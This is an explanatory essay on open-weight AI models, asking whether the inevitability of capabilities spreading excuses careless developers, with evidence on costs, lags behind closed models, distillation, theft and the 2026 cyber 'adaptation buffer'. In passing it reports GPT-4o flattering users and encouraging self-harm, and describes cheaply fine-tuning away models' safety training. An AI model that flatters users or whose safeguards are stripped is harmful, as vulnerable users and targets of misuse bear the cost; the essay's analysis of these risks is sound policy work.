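# Open-weight AI models and responsibility for reckless development

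## Open-weight models and the argument from inevitability

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its trained numerical parameters, called weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor how people use it and cut them off. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by months, and many people infer that dangerous abilities will become available to everyone whatever any single company does. The inevitability argument is the further claim that a company that behaves carelessly therefore deserves little or no blame.

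### What publishing the weights changes

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers and a modest amount of code that runs them. Training adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs are good. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing and gives the recipient the whole model.

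Developers can give outsiders different degrees of access to a model. Some offer it only through a chat application, some sell access so that other companies can use the model in their own software, and some also let customers adapt the model while the weights stay on the developer's machines. All of these are closed models. A model is open-weight when the public can download its weights. People often call such models "open source", usually inaccurately, because most developers withhold the training data and code, and some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences.

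A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to withdraw it, as two OpenAI releases from 2025 show. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could not have withdrawn it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use these two releases to explain why they call open release irreversible. A hosting site can delete its copy, which puts off casual users, but a determined person will find another. The developer also cannot repair the copies people already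 have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a corrected version helps only if people using the old one choose to switch. Even the companies behind the July 2026 open letter defending open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), grant that published weights are beyond the developer's control. A developer therefore has to take most of its precautions before release.

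Open release also weakens safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. In a closed service, these include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and banning accounts. The filters, monitoring and bans sit outside the model, so a person running their own copy can do without them. The refusal training is part of the weights, but it can be removed cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Llama 2 is now old, but the problem remains. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards, and they think developers can at best make such changes onerous. Ordinary customising with harmless data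 can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally.

In one respect, open-weight and closed models differ only in degree, since researchers have also stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's customisation service, though a developer can shut down such a service at once. As Bengio and colleagues note, many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove protections, but the concern is about the few who have both.

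Still, open-weight models have real benefits. People can run them without sending private data to anyone, adapt them to languages that no large company supports, and study their workings independently. Anthropic did not sign the July letter, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in the company's *Our position on open-weights models*.

### Three premises and a conclusion

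Written out in full, the inevitability argument runs like this:

1. Dangerous capabilities will become openly available whatever any one developer does.
2. So one developer's conduct changes the total harm little.
3. Conduct that changes the total harm little deserves little blame.

Therefore a developer's carelessness is excused.

This argument is a reconstruction. Most people who reason along these lines assert only one or two of its premises. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, ends *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* by saying "There's no way to fully kill open models". That is the premise about spread, and he does not use it to excuse any particular company. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, reports the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", by which supporters of open weights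 mean that bad people will get such models regardless, so good people should have them too. The slogan is an argument about policy and has no bearing on whether a given laboratory did its testing.

The policy researcher Helen Toner goes furthest in accepting that AI capabilities will spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, an essay in her newsletter Rising Tide, she argues that once someone has reached a given level of capability, the cost of reaching it again falls so fast that trying to restrict it permanently would be both futile and oppressive. But she complains that many opponents of such controls "seem to think the argument can stop here", when the danger that prompted the controls remains and society still has to prepare for it. So even someone who firmly believes that capabilities will spread can think that a great deal depends on what people do in the meantime.

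The premises need different kinds of support. The claim about spread is a forecast, so it can be tested against evidence about costs and about how far open models trail closed ones.

The claim about difference compares a world in which the developer was careful with one in which it was not. This claim does not follow from inevitability, because a capability may be certain to spread while one developer still affects how soon that happens, in what form, and how well defenders have prepared. "Little" is also ambiguous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that misuse of AI was going to injure 10,000 people and one company's carelessness made it 10,050. The company has added only half of one per cent to the total, but it has injured fifty people.

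The claim about blame is a moral principle, so no measurement could establish it. Someone can accept every fact about how models spread and what difference one developer makes, and still reject the principle. If a night watchman sleeps through a shift when nobody tries to break in, his sleeping changes nothing, but his employer still has grounds for complaint. Whether a careless AI developer resembles the watchman is an ethical question, but the example shows that the principle needs a defense beyond the forecast.

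### Who might use the argument

Developers that publish their weights are the natural users of the argument from inevitability, and they can make it carefully. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company explains that, since neither model was at the frontier, it mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. To find out, it ran its own tests across a range of harms, gave four outside organisations early access, and altered the models itself to see how badly they could behave. It concluded that added risk was unlikely. It also called such a finding "important but not sufficient", examined whether the models made harmful abilities easier to use, and rejected indiscriminate release. A careless publisher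 would claim that its release makes no difference without investigating whether that is true.

A closed developer can also use the inevitability argument to justify weakening its safeguards. It would reason that a customer it turns away will get the same help from an open-weight model, so the refusal loses revenue and prevents nothing. Whether that is true depends on what open models can do at the time. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, written when the Chinese company Moonshot announced the model of that name, suggests an overall gap of perhaps three to five months. During that gap, a customer who wants the most capable help has no equally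 good alternative. The argument is strongest for requests that existing open models already handle well, and a company at the frontier cannot assume that all the requests it refuses are of that sort. Unlike a publisher of open weights, the company can restore its safeguards later, but it cannot undo what happened in the meantime.

A developer may also be careless in testing or security, whether or not it intends to publish its model. If it skimped on testing, it has no basis for arguing that the model adds little to what is already available, because it hasn't found out what the model can do. Even if the claim turns out to be true, the developer will have been right only by luck.

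Poor security could let someone steal a closed model, which would then be something like an open-weight model released without any preparation. Bengio and colleagues observe that closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and that thieves would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate company. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, so this remains a risk rather than a documented harm. But a stolen model might well do things that no open model yet could, in which case it would be false to claim that those capabilities were already available.

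Toner limits her argument to bad actors misusing a fixed level of ability, and says explicitly that it does not apply to the risk of losing control of the most advanced systems. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the systems inside the leading laboratories are far ahead of open-weight models at AI research, and that the gap is probably widening. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has an interest in this conclusion. Still, if a laboratory loses control of a system that only it has, it cannot point to an open-weight model that would have done the same.

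### Justification and excuse

People who defend a developer may be offering a justification or an excuse, and each requires them to show something different. They justify an act by arguing that it was right, and excuse it by accepting that it was wrong but arguing that the developer is less to blame for it. For example, a driver who runs a red light to let an ambulance through is justified, while one who runs it during an unforeseeable seizure is excused.

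Thinking Machines justifies its release on the grounds that it does good and, on the evidence the company gathered, adds no material risk. The case for building powerful AI quickly before less scrupulous people do, a close relative of the inevitability argument, is also a justification. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacks a version of it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under Alexander's plan, the more responsible companies race ahead, use their lead to work on safety, and release their systems only at the last moment before others overtake them. Buterin finds the plan more thoughtful in tone than the openly domineering talk of some technologists, but functionally about the same, since both groups see themselves as the good guys and conclude that they should accelerate. Whether or not he is right, the plan's supporters are not asking for leniency, because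 they think racing is the right thing to do.

Someone who makes the inevitability argument, as reconstructed, admits that the developer was careless but asks for leniency. This is an odd excuse, because excuses normally cite something about the agent, such as unavoidable ignorance or pressure that few would have withstood. This one cites a fact about the rest of the world, that somebody else would have supplied the capability. We could know this without knowing what the developer knew, what it could reasonably have done, or why it did not do it. The excuse therefore depends entirely on the premise about blame.

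In practice, a company's defence can shift from justifying a release to excusing it. The company may first say that it was right to publish because comparable models were already available. If it turns out that the company never ran the tests needed to know this, it may then say that the tests would have made no difference. The first reply requires an honest account of benefits and harms, judged on what the company knew at the time, and a company that resorts to the second has given up on providing one. The difference also matters for other developers, who may copy a justified release but not one that was merely excusable.

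### Opposing a ban, judging a release

Much of the public debate about open-weight models is about whether governments should restrict them, which is a separate question from whether a particular developer behaved badly. Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because he thinks the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Lambert thinks a country that banned open models would lose its influence over the technology, but he allows that there may be a threshold of hacking ability above which releasing a model's weights becomes "morally grey".

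In 2024 the NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications, warned that access to a model's weights lets people remove its safety features. It still concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government build its ability to monitor open-weight models and act later. This conclusion applied to open-weight models as a category and did not clear any individual developer.

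The dispute over whether a ban could be enforced does not settle the matter either. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that a ban could be at least partly enforced, because most users depend on hosting sites and cloud providers that American law can reach. If that is wrong and every ban would fail, legislators should not spend time on one, but that would not entitle a company to publish a model without checking what it could do.

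Someone who wants tight restrictions can also think well of a developer that lawfully published a thoroughly tested model whose dangers nobody could have detected at the time. Such cases are harder to judge than they should be because, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), there are no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. But conduct can be examined without those standards. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines which specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack. Even someone who opposes every restriction on open weights can look for such mistakes, and call a release reckless if the company knew of a substantial risk and published anyway without good reason.

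## Do capabilities spread whatever one developer does?

The first premise of the inevitability argument is a forecast that capabilities will spread. Nathan Lambert puts it bluntly in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, writing that open models will cross all the key thresholds of capability "eventually and regardless of legality". He may well be right, but people mean different things when they call the spread inevitable, and evidence for one meaning often doesn't support another.

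### What "inevitable" might mean

The strongest claim is that capabilities are certain to spread for technical reasons, because falling costs guarantee that everyone will get them, whatever companies and governments would prefer. A weaker claim is that spread is likely under present incentives. Companies have good reasons to publish weights, governments mostly let them, and publication will continue as long as both remain true. A third, separate claim is that spread doesn't depend on any single developer's choices, so if one company shut down tomorrow, the same capabilities would still become openly available.

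One of these claims can be true while another is false. If only one company in the world published weights and had every commercial reason to continue, capabilities would be likely to spread, but whether they did would depend entirely on that company. If twenty companies published comparable models, no single one would matter much, but a treaty binding all twenty could still end the practice.

Someone who wants to excuse a particular developer needs independence. Technical certainty would supply it, but the fact that incentives favour publication would not.

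### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The technical case rests on Helen Toner's distinction in Rising Tide between two things a government might try to control. One is the frontier, or what the best current models can do. Training the best model costs more every year, so few organisations can do it, and a government could plausibly keep track of them. The other is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, and Toner's point about falling costs applies to this second target.

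Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up suspicious of anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. With AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Most worries about misuse concern a fixed level of capability. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network needs a model that is good enough to do it, not the best in the world.

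Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, has measured how quickly the cost falls. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year.

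The main example is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent at about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. This drop is faster than average because the cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the cost falls less than fivefold a year.

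Suppose a hacking job costs $10,000 in computing when a model can first do it. At the average rate, it would cost about $770 a year later and about $59 a year after that. These numbers are invented, and price falls measured on exams and chess puzzles may not carry over to hacking. Estimates of the rate also differ. *The Price of Progress*, a separate study from November 2025, puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year and cites earlier estimates from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

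The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some direct evidence on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares what two models cost to run on security tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, cost $12.50 a task. V4-Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later, cost 28 cents. Those are advertised prices, which also reflect how much profit each company wants to make.

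These figures all measure the cost of using an already trained model. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling* (2026) likewise describes Epoch AI's subject as the cost of running models that meet a set level of performance. Both models in the exam example are closed, so the 725-fold fall in cost happened without OpenAI publishing any weights, and OpenAI could still monitor or ban the customers who benefited. Low prices show that many people could afford a capability, but not that anyone has made it impossible to control.

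The cost of training matters more for spread, and it has also fallen, though apparently more slowly. Epoch AI publishes estimates of models' training computation alongside their scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and scores 126. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and scores 133. A developer could therefore get a better score 21 months later with less than a sixth of the computation, a fall of roughly threefold a year. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the figures leave out the experiments that come before a final training run. Still, Toner's claim holds for training as well as use.

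Even after that fall, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 is far beyond a hobbyist's means. A single high-end AI chip, doing perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 260 years. If the computation required kept falling threefold a year, the same chip would still need about a year five years from now. Until then, someone with a large budget has to train the model and then choose to publish it.

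### How abilities pass between developers

A developer that is catching up can save money by copying ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. When OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, several rivals built their own within months, some with several times less training computation. The essay describes one possible cause as a "four minute mile" effect, in which others put more effort into something once one laboratory shows that it can be done. The first laboratory can therefore speed up the spread even if it publishes nothing.

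Distillation goes further, because the developer that is catching up trains its model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of prompts. This transfers some of what the stronger model learned without the developer having to repeat the work behind it. DeepSeek openly used the outputs of its own R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A model's size limits how much it can learn this way. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. The largest of the distilled models in Ho's comparison, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 per cent, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9 per cent.

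Distillation requires a modest amount of text. Ho estimates that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax, another Chinese company, may have obtained 100 billion from interactions with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. But Ho doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. He thinks it probably narrows such a gap severalfold, and that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use.

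People disagree about how much distillation has contributed to the progress of Chinese open models. Interconnects treats the strength of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as evidence that distilling American models contributed little to it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model is weaker at exploiting software flaws. Both could be partly right, since some abilities are easier than others to learn from another model's outputs. Ho also points out that good reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale training by trial and error, which a developer has to do for itself.

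Weights can also spread through theft or leaks. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them on a public forum. A thief who took a frontier model's weights would not need to distil the model or wait for costs to fall. But theft is a poor basis for the inevitability argument, because its success depends heavily on how well the developer protects its weights. A company with weak security cannot treat the resulting spread as inevitable.

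### Why anyone gives weights away

Companies that publish weights give away something that cost a great deal to make. According to Lambert, most of the Chinese companies that do this want to build the best model they can, just as OpenAI and Anthropic do. He says they started publishing weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from developers around San Francisco who would otherwise have ignored them.

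In July 2026, the head of the software company Kong told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged because leading closed models were "too expensive" (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Mozilla's chief technology officer said that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. Anyone can host a published model and compete on price, which limits what a closed company can charge for something similar. That hurts the leading companies a lot but does little harm to a company that is behind.

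The strongest open models are Chinese, but American companies also publish open-weight models. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, and OpenAI and Thinking Machines have published models too. So the practice does not depend on one country's business conditions.

The Chinese government has encouraged open releases. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". In November, People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) celebrated the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the largest open model in the world. Lambert sees an economic strategy behind the support, similar to the one China has followed with cars and solar panels, of getting the product widely adopted first and making money from it later.

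But the support has conditions. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi turned directly from openness to ensuring "security and controllability" in his speech, and that Chinese law on generative AI gives development and security equal weight. Webster concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance them. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that analysts had warned even before the speech that the rules might soon change. State encouragement makes publication more likely for now, but it also makes much of the supply depend on one government's preferences.

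### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models keep reaching levels that closed models reached earlier, as we would expect if capabilities spread. The length of the delay depends on what people measure and how.

AISI's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities combined two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that require ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

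AISI also placed the models in simulated computer networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack without help. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

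AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it thinks it slightly underestimated the open models by not tuning its setup to suit them. More importantly, the closed models that GLM-5.2 had caught up with dated from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen, and the results don't show how long open models will take to match them. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. When closed models have just improved sharply, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

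Epoch AI's latest estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities, from October 2026, is slightly longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the difference between their estimates does not show that the gap widened over the summer.

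Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones in general ability by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

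The most recent general figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), which compared scores on a different index on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored at a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days before that date. When Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so an estimate made at the moment of release will be shorter than an average over the whole period.

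Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from outside companies hosting the open models badly during private testing. All of these measurements also start when a closed model becomes publicly available, so they miss whatever the leading companies had working internally before that.

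The lag also varies over time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that it widens when closed developers open a new era of capability, then narrows as others learn the method. Forecasters can easily mistake one part of that cycle for a trend. Axios reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly tested general ability rather than cyber capabilities, so the release did not refute Amodei, but it made a long lead look less secure.

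Some plainly dangerous abilities have already spread to open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce and needed a single click from the victim.

### What could slow or stop the spread

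Every open-weight model exists because a company decided to publish it, and companies can change their policies on publishing. In July 2024, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". According to Epoch AI, by April 2026 Meta was reportedly keeping its next generation of models closed, with open versions to follow "eventually". Alibaba had long kept its largest models closed, but in July 2026 it announced that it would publish one.

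*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 requiring a separate formal approval before anyone may publish the weights of a model it has cleared for its own online service. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but the policy gives it a regular opportunity to withhold them.

Governments can also refuse to allow open release. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to transferring the underlying technology overseas but not to online services, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed a registration process for open release. China is therefore building the means to stop publication, though it has not yet done so. A refusal by either Beijing or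 DeepSeek would affect only later models.

One company's decision can also change what others do. After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, several Chinese laboratories followed, and Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as a motive. This counts against the claim that capabilities spread whatever one developer does, because the incentives that make publication likely today partly result from one developer's decision.

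Closed developers affect the lag too. If distillation speeds up trailing companies, it does so only with models they can access. Ho notes that a leading laboratory could keep its most powerful models to itself or offer them only to selected customers. It could also cut off accounts that seem to be harvesting outputs. Such measures could keep rivals from using distillation as a shortcut, but they would not stop a rival that trains well on its own, which is how Lambert sees Moonshot.

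Chips are a harder constraint. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, and domestic chips do not yet make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Some chips still get through. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth into China through Malaysia. Chinese developers are also using their chips more efficiently. Moonshot says changes to Kimi K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computation into ability.

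Ho expects the gap between American and Chinese models to stay about the same or widen over the next two or three years. He says it might also widen because companies with the best models can use them to speed up their own research more than competitors can with weaker models.

Running the largest open models is expensive as well. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. The H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 18 of them just to hold the model. At tens of thousands of dollars a chip, they would cost several hundred thousand dollars. The model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each word, but this reduces the computation needed, not the memory. Most people will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which can monitor their use and cut them off, much as a closed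 developer can.

That protection is temporary. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, at least on the benchmarks it used. Someone who cannot run this year's largest open model may be able to do the same job at home next year with a much smaller one.

### Which meaning survives

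Falling costs increase the number of organisations that could build a model with a given capability, but none of them has to publish it, so the capability's spread is not technically certain. The claim that spread is inevitable becomes more plausible as a capability ages, because costs may eventually fall so far that thousands of groups could train such a model and one of them would surely release it. The spread of capabilities now at the frontier still depends on a fairly small number of companies, most of which can be named.

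The evidence suggests that capabilities are likely to spread under present incentives. Companies in two countries publish strong models for commercial reasons, the Chinese government encourages them, and open models have repeatedly matched closed ones within months. This outlook could change quickly if Beijing changed its policy. It would be reasonable to plan for a dangerous capability to become openly available within about a year of its first appearance, though this is not guaranteed.

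One developer can affect when capabilities spread, but not whether they eventually do. If Moonshot had never existed, other companies would still have brought open models to the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro eventually. On 3 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, compared with 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without any Chinese models, the lag would therefore have been 84 days longer. The difference would have been larger still before Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. AISI's results for hacking suggest a similar difference. Without GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models it tested would have been DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which matched a closed model from November 2025 on the short tasks. The lag in June would then have been about seven months instead of four.

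These comparisons are rough because other companies might have moved faster with less competition, or slower without Chinese work to build on. They suggest that a leading publisher can bring a capability forward by weeks or months. A company at the closed frontier may have a larger effect, because its rivals cannot imitate, distil or steal what nobody has built yet.

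## What a delay of months is worth

The timing of an event can matter a great deal even when the event is certain. In a town that floods every spring, people still care whether the water comes before or after they finish the levee. Someone defending a careless company therefore can't dismiss a few weeks or months as a detail just because the capability was coming anyway.

### The adaptation buffer

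Helen Toner builds her argument in Rising Tide on the gap between the best models and widely available ones. She calls this gap an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people already know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Governments could prepare for hacking by helping power and water companies rework their security and by planning for recovery after a major attack. They could prepare for biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA, funding drugs that work against many viruses and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and means these only as a sketch.

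*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability without changing the capability or how far it has spread. In one of its examples, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to get into its files. The company can protect itself without anyone controlling the model. It can make staff contact details harder to find, so that the criminal is less likely to try. It can train staff to spot such emails and limit who can open sensitive files, so that an attempt is less likely to work. It can also keep false documents on its servers, so that a successful theft does less damage.

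Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can delay the date when a capability becomes widely available, and she supports the current practice of keeping frontier models private while open equivalents follow later. Researchers can also identify a dangerous capability sooner so that preparation starts earlier, for example by running trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

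She does not promise that any of this will be enough. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Even one threat could outpace the defences if somebody found a technique that made already released models much better at hacking. She leaves out loss of control because societies have long experience of people misusing dangerous tools, but none of machines smarter than people.

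### Six months of exposure or two

Suppose defenders learn of a dangerous capability in month 0 and will have their defences ready in month 8. Suppose also that the capability does the same amount of harm in every month when it is public and the defences are not ready. If a developer publishes it in month 2, there are six months of exposure, compared with two if the developer waits until month 6. The earlier release does three times as much harm, although release was certain in both cases.

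In general, release in month *t* leaves 8 − *t* months of exposure. Each month of delay prevents one month of harm until the defences are ready, after which further delay prevents no more harm.

This assumes that nobody else publishes in the meantime. If a rival would have released an equivalent model in month 3, a developer that publishes in month 2 has added one month of exposure rather than four. Rivals make the added harm smaller, but someone is still harmed during the extra month.

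The example also assumes that defenders work as hard before the release as after it. Suppose instead that the defences take eight months of work at full pace, and that defenders work at only a fraction *f* of that pace until the release in month *t*. Exposure then lasts 8 − *ft* months. If *f* is a quarter, release in month 2 leaves 7.5 months of exposure and release in month 6 leaves 6.5, so a four-month delay shortens exposure by only one month. If *f* is zero, exposure lasts eight months in both cases, and the delay only postpones the harm.

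Delay is useful even if defences will never be ready, because the harm continues from release onwards and each month of delay is a month without it. Delay loses its value when defenders could protect people but will not start until the capability is public. Its value therefore depends largely on what defenders do with the time.

### What defenders did in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. The head start lasted less than five months. At the end of August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that it too had a strong ability to build complete attacks without human help. They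 work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

Large companies made good use of the time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Other businesses patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a model already on general sale. They could move quickly because they were fixing their own code.

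Volunteers usually maintain the open-source software on which much of the internet runs, and they have been slower to fix flaws. On 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 1,596 flaws reported to open-source projects and 97 patched (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, the figures were 5,087 and 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share patched had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of reported flaws not known to be patched had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

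The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the early results, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic had explained in May that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before its details become public, and that it was probably missing some patches. The first explanation no longer works, because the 90 days have passed for flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, they would cover less than 40 per cent of the reports. Missed patches could still explain some of the shortfall, and so could false alarms, since Anthropic sent many reports without an independent check.

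Governments used the time less well than the large companies did. In June the cybersecurity chiefs of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that organisations had months to act. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, a review of the period from April to the summer, argues that the American government put restricting models ahead of helping hospitals, utilities and other essential services defend themselves. The government announced a clearinghouse for software flaws only in July. The review also notes that the median time to fix flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting has risen from 32 days to 43.

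A patch protects users only once they install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a summary of the Firefox experiment, found that once a model like GLM-5.3 is public, every published fix can guide attacks on people who have not yet updated. A fix that reached users before August was therefore worth more than the same fix in October.

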